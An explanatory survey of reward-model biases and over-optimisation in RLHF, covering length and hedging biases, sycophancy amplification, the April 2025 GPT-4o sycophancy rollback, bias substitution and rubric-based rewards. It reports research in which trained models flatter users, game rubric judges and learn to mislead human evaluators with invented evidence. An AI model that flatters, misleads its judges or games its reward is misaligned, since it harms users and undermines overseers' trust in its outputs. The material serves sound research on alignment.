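In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to infer people's biases. One of their examples is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. An observer who assumes that people's mistakes are random can't tell that the student underestimated the work. An observer who assumes that the student overvalues the short term may conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and an AI system might then delete the draft so that the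 student can write it again.

Shah and colleagues had a neural network learn how a person plans, instead of choosing a bias in advance. They assumed that people plan in the same way across similar tasks, and also that either people are close to optimal or the observer knows what they want in some of the tasks. Economists have used the second of these alternatives to study professional tennis players. A server wants to win the game, so researchers can treat the reward as known and work out what the player wrongly believes about different serves.

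In simulated navigation tasks, learning the planner gave better estimates of the reward than assuming the wrong bias, but replacing an exact planning calculation with a neural network introduced errors much larger than this benefit. The experiment used artificial agents with biases the researchers had programmed, so it is weak evidence of how well the approach would work on people.

A developer could include questions with known answers in the preference data. If annotators choose a long wrong answer to a maths problem over a short correct one, the developer can estimate how strongly length sways them and correct for it elsewhere. The correction assumes that length sways them equally on other tasks, such as judging condolence notes. Shah and colleagues consider such assumptions strong, since people may use different shortcuts for different tasks. But a developer could at least check whether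 a correction estimated on maths also works on history.

### What reward models reward

Researchers can test a trained reward model for biases by changing one property of an answer and checking whether the score changes. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this with five open reward models in *One Bias After Another*. One was an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model, and the other four were at or near the top of RewardBench 2, a widely used benchmark.

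The test for length used school maths problems, each with an incorrect answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words, and a padded correct one of about 477 words. A reader might reasonably mark down padding, but a padded correct answer should still score above an incorrect one. The older model did no better than chance at choosing the correct answer when it was concise, but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias, and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a padded correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

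Hedged answers also scored lower. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the one without the hedge. When the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Changing the order of the options also produced deviations of 2% to 28%, depending on position.

The test for agreement with the user used questions that each reward model answered correctly, with the user's suggestion added to the prompt.

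| Reward model | Agrees when the user is wrong | Agrees when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| Older DeBERTa model | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI, 8 billion parameters | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 0.6 billion | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama, 8 billion | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen, 8 billion | 23.7% | 95.9% |

Ideally, the first column would be 0% and the second 100%. The AllenAI model almost always follows the user when the user is right and does so more than half the time when the user is wrong, which looks like real deference. The older model abandons a correct answer 40% of the time even when the user suggests that same answer, so some of its failures are probably due to confusion over the extra text.

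Other effects are small. Fein and colleagues measured whether rewards rise when a response resembles the writing of a particular language model, using 4,800 responses and ten language models. The average correlation was only about 0.1, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in how the reward models ranked responses. For individual language models, it reached 0.2 to 0.4, or 4% to 16% of the variation. These figures may overstate the bias, because responses that resemble a better model's writing deserve higher rewards. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) added minor politeness markers to the worse response in each pair, and one reward model's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%.

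Most of these tests use questions with right answers, because otherwise it is hard to tell whether the reward model's score is wrong. If a user says they prefer a warm tone, a reward model isn't biased for favouring a warm reply, but nobody has an answer key that separates replies that serve the user's wishes from replies that flatter them.

### What the benchmarks measure

Most benchmarks for reward models count how often the model scores a response marked as better above one marked as worse. RewardBench 2 does this for a wide range of tasks, including reasoning, chat and safety. RM-Bench also varies the style of the responses. The originals are detailed and use Markdown formatting, and a language model rewrites each one in two plainer styles, one detailed but in plain text and the other short. The benchmark compares better and worse responses in every combination of styles. The better response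 has the more elaborate style in the Easy split, the styles match in the Normal split, and the worse response has the more elaborate style in the Hard split.

The six reward models that Sun and colleagues tested averaged 88.1% on the Easy split, 74.2% on Normal and 46.2% on Hard, which is slightly worse than chance.

A reward model's benchmark accuracy is an incomplete guide to how a policy will turn out, because the benchmark averages over pairs while training favors whatever scores highest. Suppose a reward model ranks 100 candidate answers correctly, except that it puts the worst one first. It gets 99 of the 4,950 pairs wrong, so its accuracy is 98%, but a developer who uses it to pick the best of the 100 answers will get the worst one.

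A developer can use a benchmark to rule out a poor reward model, but still has to train a policy to find out whether a good score is enough. In their review of earlier work, Oprea and Bâra report that high accuracy on familiar kinds of comparisons doesn't guarantee a well-behaved policy. Fein and colleagues cite a finding that RLHF works better when the reward model and the policy start from the same language model, which no score for the reward model alone can capture. Their corrections for length lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. But when they used the corrected models to pick the best of 64 answers to maths problems, the share of correct picks rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Both changes are tiny, so this shows only that the two measures can move in different directions.

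### Correcting the data

One way to remove a bias is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the unwanted feature. A few ties can remove a bias that a million ordinary pairs could not. In the Peru example, if two equally good answers have different lengths, their rewards differ only by w_ℓ. Counting the tie as half a vote for each answer makes the loss smallest when w_ℓ is zero, which leaves all of the 1.10 on quality.

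Moya and colleagues studied which ties to add. A tie changes nothing if the model already scores both answers equally, so they chose the ties whose answers the model scored most differently. In one task, a small Llama model recommended hotels whose value depended on price, distance and star rating. Seven irrelevant details, such as the age of the building, correlated positively with value in training but negatively in the test. Test accuracy was 92.1% with 500 ties chosen this way and 74.6% with 500 random ties. In a second task, where the irrelevant feature was the number of emojis, accuracy was 68.4% with selected ties and 59.3% with random ones.

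The researchers built these tasks, so they knew which features didn't matter. With real preferences, someone has to decide whether two answers are equally good. A developer who marks "Lima" and the paragraph as a tie would be wrong if the user asked for one word.

Counterfactual pairs rely on the same knowledge. A developer changes one property of an answer, keeps everything else the same, and uses the two versions for training or testing. This is easy for formatting, since a program can delete the headings and asterisks. But making a condolence note less sentimental changes what it says to Dana, so it is no longer clear that only the style has changed.

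Wang and colleagues changed how much each training pair counts without changing the answers. For each of 74,508 pairs, they estimated how giving it more weight would affect the reward model's performance on the three RM-Bench splits. They then chose weights that should improve performance on the Hard split but reduce it on the Easy split. In the roughly 5% of pairs with negative weights, they swapped the winner and the loser.

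| Reward models | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Wang and colleagues, new weights | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |
| Sun and colleagues, six models unchanged | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| Sun and colleagues, format features removed | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |

Some loss on the Easy split is expected, because a model that relies on style gets those pairs right for the wrong reason. But the new weights also did real damage on safety prompts that a model should answer, where accuracy on the Easy split fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The better response to these prompts is usually a full answer and the worse one a short refusal, so a reward model that has learned to penalize length scores the refusal higher. Wang and colleagues traced most of this drop to a small group of training pairs in which the losing response was a short refusal.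 Their method also assumes that RM-Bench represents the bias correctly, and uses it both to set the weights and to measure the improvement.

### Editing the reward model's internals

A developer can also correct a reward model after training. Fein and colleagues averaged the model's internal activations on padded answers and subtracted the average on concise ones to get a direction that represents length. They removed that direction from the activations before the model computed a score, which cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07 in the older model. A similar correction reduced the penalty for expressing doubt.

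The method didn't work for agreement with the user. Every version that lowered the reward models' scores for agreeing with users who were wrong also lowered them for agreeing with users who were right, or caused some other loss. The method assumes that the unwanted feature has its own direction, which carries nothing useful. Agreeing with a user who is right is part of giving a correct answer, so it is not surprising that the assumption fails there.

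Sun and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates activations into features, most of which are inactive at any moment. They used 500 pairs of responses, with and without Markdown, to identify ten features that respond to formatting, then switched those features off. The table shows the results. When they instead subtracted the average difference in activations, one reward model's accuracy rose from 47.3% to 81.5% on the Hard split but fell from 88.9% to 20.8% on the Easy split. The model now scored plain text higher even when the plain answer was worse.

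All of these methods need someone to name the unwanted feature first. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can sometimes be unnecessary if there are many annotators who differ enough. Under some technical assumptions, including that each annotator's reward is a simple weighted sum of hidden features, the wanted features are the ones that every annotator's choices depend on. This requires every annotator to care about all the wanted features, and no unwanted feature to sway all of them. With a single annotator, however consistent, the second condition fails if anything unwanted affects their choices. It can also fail with a large group. If every annotator marks down answers that express doubt, the method will classify confidence as a wanted feature.

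## What goes wrong when a model is trained hard on the reward

A reward model can predict people's choices well on ordinary answers and still be a poor training target, because training pushes the language model toward the highest-scoring answers, including any whose high scores are mistakes.

Suppose the base policy writes a broken answer once in a thousand tries. Every normal answer scores 0, but the reward model mistakenly gives the broken one a 5. A developer who tests the reward model on a few hundred answers will probably miss the problem. But the optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp(β × reward), so broken answers make up 13% of its output at β = 1 and 96% at β = 2. Best-of-N sampling, in which the base policy writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, causes the same problem without any training. The chance of keeping a broken answer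 is about 1% when N is 10 and 63% when N is 1,000.

Researchers call this over-optimisation. Past some point, the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse.

### The gold reward experiment

At OpenAI, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurement of the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge answers at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the "gold" reward. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

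The proxy reward kept climbing, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the base policy. Two simple formulas fitted the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

Here a describes how much the policy gains early on, and b describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces that gain (Gao and colleagues call them α and β). The derivative is zero at the peak, which is at d = a/2b for best-of-N and d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their peaks came later and were higher. The team chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

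Two kinds of error contribute to the curve. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus random noise, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for high noise. With bell-shaped noise that varies as much as the gold reward does, each extra point of proxy reward brings only half a point of gold reward, so the gold reward rises more slowly but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the second kind of error, which occurs on answers unlike any in the training data. For example, if the proxy has learned to reward length, the policy may write answers so long that the extra length no longer helps.

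The gold reward was another reward model's score, so the experiment measured how far a proxy diverges from its labels. Gao and colleagues point out that labels can also differ from what people intend, which their experiment doesn't capture.

### What later work has added

The curve appears even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward.

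Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a limit of K on the KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{K,\ \ln M\}}$$

The intuition is that M comparisons can cover at most 2M answers, and the best of n random draws from a bell curve is only about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average. To test the rule, they had a 70-billion-parameter reward model label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, trained proxies on them, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached. The rule explained 95% to 99% of the variation. Over that range, M grows 500-fold while √(ln M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6.

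For the smallest proxies, ln M without the square root fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from the base policy instead of training new policies, and they have not yet tested the rule with human preferences.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) compares a policy trained on the proxy with one trained equally hard on the gold reward, and shows that the gap between them grows exponentially with the proxy's error and with what this text calls β. The broken answers above show the same exponential growth, since their odds are multiplied by exp(5β).

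### Sycophancy as amplified agreement

Sycophancy is agreement with a user's false belief. If Marek says that his kiosk plan covers every cost, but it leaves out the rent, an answer that congratulates him on his thoroughness is sycophantic. A reward model that predicts annotators' preferences perfectly could still encourage such answers if annotators tend to prefer them.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes this worse. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. For the optimal policy π*,

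$$P_{\pi^*}(\text{agree}) - P_{\pi_0}(\text{agree}) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\big(A,\ e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}$$

The covariance on the right measures whether agreeing answers have a higher average exp(βr) than correcting ones, among answers sampled from the base policy π₀. Z, the normalising constant from the formula for π*, is positive, so agreement increases exactly when the covariance is positive.

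Suppose the base policy agrees 30% of the time, and the reward r is 1 for agreement and 0 for correction. At β = 1, exp(βr) is 2.72 for agreement and 1 for correction. The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1) = 0.361, and Z is 0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.516. Dividing the covariance by Z gives 0.238, so agreement rises by 24 percentage points to 54%.

| β | Agreement if the base policy agrees 30% of the time | Agreement if it agrees 1% of the time |
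|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% |
| 1 | 54% | 3% |
| 3 | 90% | 17% |
| 5 | 98% | 60% |

Shapira and colleagues note that amplification nearly disappears when the base policy is so confident that it almost never agrees with the falsehood. The last column shows that this protection weakens as the model is trained harder on the reward.

A Bradley–Terry model learns a gap of one point if annotators pick the agreeing answer 73% of the time. A much weaker bias has the same effect under stronger training. If annotators pick that answer only 55% of the time, the gap is 0.2 points, and agreement reaches 54% at β = 5.

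Comparing average rewards doesn't always show whether training will make a behavior more or less common. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99 in 100 agreeing answers score 0 and the other scores 5. Agreement averages only 0.05, and training at β = 0.5 reduces it from 30% of answers to 22%. But as β increases, training increasingly favors the rare high-scoring answers, and agreement rises to 28% at β = 1 and 93% at β = 2. A developer who tried gentle training first would have concluded that the reward discouraged sycophancy.

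### How often rewards favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested these predictions on factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer ("I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure") or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

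They then split the prompts by whether agreeing or correcting answers scored higher, and applied best-of-N to answers from an ordinary model given no instruction to agree or disagree. Sycophancy increased with N on prompts where agreement scored higher and decreased with N on prompts where correction did. A version of the model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic overall than the version before reinforcement learning.

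The best-of-N result is the stronger evidence, because the researchers predicted the direction for each group in advance, using answers from a different model. It also means that hard training made the model more honest on most of these prompts, but that doesn't cancel out the harm to users on the others. The questions also all had known answers, and it is harder to say which answers are corrections when the user asks about a business plan or a quarrel with a friend.

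Shapira and colleagues also show that the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing agreement is a penalty on agreeing with false beliefs. In the worked example, a penalty of one point keeps agreement at 30%. But to apply the penalty, the developer needs a program that can detect when the user is wrong and when an answer agrees with the mistake, and the policy may learn to exploit that program's errors too. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with this penalty, though they cite earlier work in which penalising agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

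People tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs. One conjecture is that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because an independent annotator is less likely to share the user's mistake.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling out the update on April 25, 2025, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

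OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

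Before the launch, the new version generally did well on the standard test sets, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it decided to go ahead because of the positive signals from users.

By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions.

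The episode fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, because the people who rated the answers had also written the prompts. It doesn't confirm the conjecture, since OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. The failure of the tests is easier to explain. The user trial measured the same kind of approval from the same people as the new reward signal did, so a model that had learned to win approval was bound to do well on it.

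### When fixing one bias creates another

Developers often respond to a known bias by changing the reward, for example by subtracting points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that this can replace one problem with another. They trained a small Llama model with a strong open reward model, using either no per-token penalty, a moderate one or a large one, and ran each setting four times.

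| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Confidence is higher on a right answer than on a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended. But the model also became more confident while getting far more trivia questions wrong, and its confidence predicted less reliably whether it was right. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have called the fix a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at the base policy's level, so the penalty caused the damage.

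Lamparth and colleagues explain this as optimization pressure moving from one feature to a related one. A phrase such as "I'm not certain, but" adds tokens, and reward models already score hedged answers lower, so a length penalty makes the policy even more likely to drop it. That probably explains the confidence. The drop in accuracy might have a simpler explanation, such as less room to work out an answer, though the result is bad for users either way. The experiment covers only one small model and one reward model.

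They also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't reveal this kind of substitution. In their construction, the same corrected reward gives identical results on the fixed set, but training with it improves one base policy and harms another. This holds even if the developer knows the true reward of every answer in the set, because the harm depends on answers outside it.

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference training. None came with the evidence needed to rule out substitution. Five made the true reward worse in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of those came from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests. Another twelve showed a measured improvement in the trained or selected answers, but their developers hadn't checked whether other biases had grown. The developers of the rest hadn't measured the true reward on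 such answers.

One of the two retested methods adjusts reward scores so that they no longer rise with answer length. Across a whole dataset, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters for training, the four strongest reward models now scored longer answers lower. In three of the four, this new bias was larger than the original one.

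### Judges who can't check the answer

Annotators may also approve an answer because they can't see what is wrong with it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training exploits this, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and people had three minutes to decide whether it was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and programmers had ten minutes to test it. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which model they were judging.

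Training barely changed how often the models were correct, but people approved their answers more often.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

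The trained models backed wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, including statistics, and contradicted themselves less often. Their programs were harder to read, so judges relied on a few simple tests of their own, which the faulty programs often passed. The judges spent at least as long on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

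In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found serious problems with the training. The reward model wasn't given the story, only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, so it couldn't reward a correct answer except by luck. The policy was given a heavily shortened story, which in 86% to 88% of cases lacked the information needed to answer the question. When they ran the original code themselves, the policy ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time.

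Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the three settings, story questions with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, switched to a newer Llama model that could read it, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the story again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

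Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the study with human judges or rerun the programming task, where about 30% of the problem descriptions had also been cut short. They report that Wen's team replied that it had deliberately limited the information, because human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. The published paper doesn't mention this.

People accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, and the replication doesn't contradict that. But the policy couldn't earn more reward by being right, so it mainly had to learn to argue more persuasively. The story experiments are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, and better evidence about training in which the judge can't see the relevant facts, as when annotators judge a condolence note without knowing Dana.

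### How much the defences help

The simplest defence is to train less hard, by making the KL penalty stronger or stopping earlier. Gao and colleagues found that the two have much the same effect. A stronger penalty made the policy stop sooner on the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Aouad and colleagues' rule suggests allowing a divergence that grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the data would justify only about 0.7 more divergence.

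A KL penalty works fairly well against broken answers, which the base policy hardly ever writes, but less well against sycophancy. In the worked example, raising agreement from 30% to 90% requires a KL divergence of only 0.78, slightly less than the 0.81 from picking the best of five answers. A limit tight enough to prevent that shift would also prevent most of the improvements that developers want from training. Even a very strong penalty only keeps agreement near 30%, where it started.

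Another defence is to collect fresh comparisons on the trained policy's answers and retrain the reward model, so that it learns about the answers training has found. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the total gold reward is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(a - b\ln\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(a - b\ln d) + b\,d\ln k$$

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of reward-model and policy training, using small models and a gold reward model in place of people. Over four rounds, the gap between the proxy and the gold reward shrank but didn't close, and most of the improvement came in the first three. Keeping all the earlier comparisons and restarting from the base policy each round worked best. Policies that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover.

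New comparisons correct the reward model's mistakes about what people prefer, but not biases in those preferences. If annotators favour agreement, a second round of labels will show the same preference. Wolf and colleagues' experiment couldn't detect this problem because it defined the gold reward as correct.

An ensemble has a similar limit. A developer trains several reward models and uses their average score, or the lowest one, so that an error in one model is not enough to give a bad answer a high score. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging enough reward models brings the policy close to one trained on the gold reward, provided the models' errors cancel out, but averaging does not remove errors they share. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which used comparisons labelled by people, found several flaws that policies still exploited under an ensemble. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment,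 averaging the reward models from successive rounds did no better than using the latest one when the models were very small, but helped more with larger ones. Reward models trained on the same annotators' choices would all learn to reward agreement, so an ensemble seems a poor defence against sycophancy.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing on the policy's own outputs. After any change to the reward, a developer would do a short training run or use best-of-N, then measure correctness and at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They advise repeating this with a second base policy, since the same reward can help one policy and harm another. These tests would have revealed the overconfidence in their own experiment, and they cost far less than a failed launch. But they can only detect problems the developer chose to measure, and somebody still has to score the answers. OpenAI, for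 example, tested the updated GPT-4o's own answers before release by asking users whether they liked them.

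## Written criteria and AI judges as the source of reward

Developers can write down a standard and have an AI judge apply it, instead of inferring one from people's choices. A written criterion such as "points out missing costs" gives a reason for preferring one response to another, which a simple comparison leaves out. The reward is still subjective, because somebody has to choose the criteria and decide how much each one counts, and the judge has to interpret them. But these decisions are now made in a document and by a judge, which other people can at least examine, rather than through thousands of annotators' choices.

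### How the methods work

Constitutional training, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, starts with a list of principles, for example that responses should be honest. The model drafts a response, criticises the draft against a principle and rewrites it, and developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten versions. An AI judge then picks the response in each pair that follows a principle better. Developers train a reward model on these choices just as they would on human comparisons, so the method still relies on the Bradley–Terry model and its assumptions.

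Anthropic's current principles are in a document by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its models. (The listed authors include several Claude models.)

A constitution applies to every request, but developers can also write a separate rubric for each prompt, usually with a language model's help. The idea comes from educational measurement, according to a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. The judge decides whether a response meets each criterion, and a program adds up the verdicts. Let w_k be the weight of criterion k, and let g_k be 1 if the judge finds that it holds and 0 otherwise. The reward is then

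$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\,g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

A rubric item with a negative weight describes something the response should avoid. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) notes that a verifiable reward is a rubric whose only item is whether the answer is correct.

A third method has the judge reason about two responses before comparing them. In *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the judge lists the meaningful differences between the responses, writes weighted criteria about them, and compares the responses on each criterion using a scale from −2 to 2. A program then takes the weighted average of the scores. The judge follows general written instructions on which kinds of criteria to prioritise and which failures it must never excuse. Nobody trains the judge for this task, so a developer can change the standard by editing the instructions.

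*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports mixed evidence on whether reasoning makes AI judges more accurate. It also warns that a judge's explanations are after-the-fact rationalisations that can't replace human review.

### Scoring a condolence note

Suppose a developer writes a five-item rubric for the condolence note to Dana, and the policy produces two candidates.

- **Formal note:** "Dear Dana, I am so sorry for the loss of your father. My thoughts are with you and your family. If there is anything I can do, please let me know."
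- **Plain note:** "Dana, I heard about your dad, and I've thought about you all week. I don't have the right words. Please don't feel you have to answer."

| Criterion | Weight | Points for the formal note | Points for the plain note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the sender is sorry | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Mentions her father | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Offers help | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Includes her family | 1 | 1 | 0 |
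| Gives advice about grieving | −2 | 2 (avoids it) | 2 (avoids it) |
| **Reward** | | **10/10 = 1.0** | **4/10 = 0.4** |

Many people would rather receive the plain note, even though every rubric item seems sensible. If the base policy is equally likely to write either note, training at β = 5 makes the formal one about 20 times as likely as the plain one.

The developer might respond by adding a penalty for stock phrases, which only the formal note contains. If the penalty's weight is −3, the formal note still wins by 10 points to 7. The plain note wins only if the penalty exceeds 6, twice the weight of any other item. Two developers who agree on all six criteria but set this penalty at 5 and 7 would train their models towards different notes. The result also depends on the judge, since a lenient one might decide that the plain note implies the sender is sorry and give it three more points.

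### Gains on open-ended tasks, and the problem of vague requests

Rubric rewards can improve a model's answers to requests with no answer key. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with several kinds of reward. It tested the resulting models on ArenaHard, where an AI judge compares answers to difficult prompts and creative-writing prompts, and on a benchmark that checks whether a model follows formatting instructions.

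| Training reward | Difficult prompts | Creative writing | Formatting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.0 | 51.6 | 84.0 |
| Automatic checks on format | 63.8 | 42.5 | 89.4 |
| Reward model with a length penalty | 71.4 | 42.3 | 79.6 |
| Rubrics for the original requests | 68.6 | 51.2 | 80.4 |
| Rubrics for rewritten requests | 76.5 | 58.9 | 82.3 |

Rubrics for the original requests didn't improve either ArenaHard score. Zhang and colleagues argue that vague requests lead to vague rubrics. No list can cover all the acceptable answers to "explain machine learning", and a general criterion such as "explains clearly" leaves the judge to decide what counts as clear.

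Making a request more specific can also go wrong. One user asked, in shaky English, what testosterone level is safe for men. A language model rewrote this as a question about the upper limit in a 2018 medical guideline. The resulting rubric required a figure that the policy couldn't verify. All four sampled answers failed all six criteria, so their identical scores provided no training signal.

Zhang and colleagues' method first collects key points from the answers of four stronger models. It then builds a scenario around one or two of those points. In one example, a sports doctor sees a reading of 1,450 ng/dL in a powerlifter's annual check-up. A language model writes the criteria by comparing a stronger model's answer with the policy's own to find what the policy leaves out. In the powerlifter example, 10 of the 13 criteria separated better answers from worse ones. A final filter keeps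 requests on which the policy currently passes 20% to 50% of the time.

The trained model also improved on legal, moral and narrative reasoning, with its average score rising from 56.4 to 62.7 in single runs. The narrative benchmark has exact answers, so its gain there, from 64.5 to 68.8, can't come from producing answers that an AI judge rates too highly.

This method makes requests easier to grade by changing what they ask. The man who asked about safe testosterone levels may have wanted reassurance or been thinking of taking the hormone, and the scenario about the powerlifter addresses neither. To do the same for the condolence note, a developer would have to invent facts about Dana. The gain in creative writing suggests that practice on precise requests carries over to looser ones, but it doesn't show that the model has become better at working out what a vague request means.

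A rubric that works at the start of training may also stop working as the policy learns to satisfy it. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore has an AI agent review the reward every five training steps. The agent looks for failures in recent responses and proposes changes to the criteria or the scoring. It adopts a change only if the new reward works better on those responses. The final model beat the starting one by 2.1 points on a writing benchmark and 4.8 on a role-play benchmark, both scored by AI judges.

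### When the rubric score rises and the answers get worse

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated two ways a rubric reward can fail. The judge may misapply the criteria, or the criteria may leave out something important. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions with AI-generated rubrics, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the results.

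The judge's mistakes can be measured as the share of criteria it newly marked as satisfied during training that all three checkers rejected. In the medical run with the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The judges' typical mistake was to give credit when a response met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or only mentioned the right topic.

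However, a stronger judge didn't fix the rubrics. The three checkers preferred the medical model trained with the stronger judge to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged the same answers without it. On scales from 1 to 7, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

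Mahmoud and colleagues suspected that the rubrics mostly rewarded adding things. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% went to avoiding something undesirable or to claims whose truth the judge had to check. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. The answers became much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. (Presence criteria also supply eight of the ten points in the rubric for Dana's note.)

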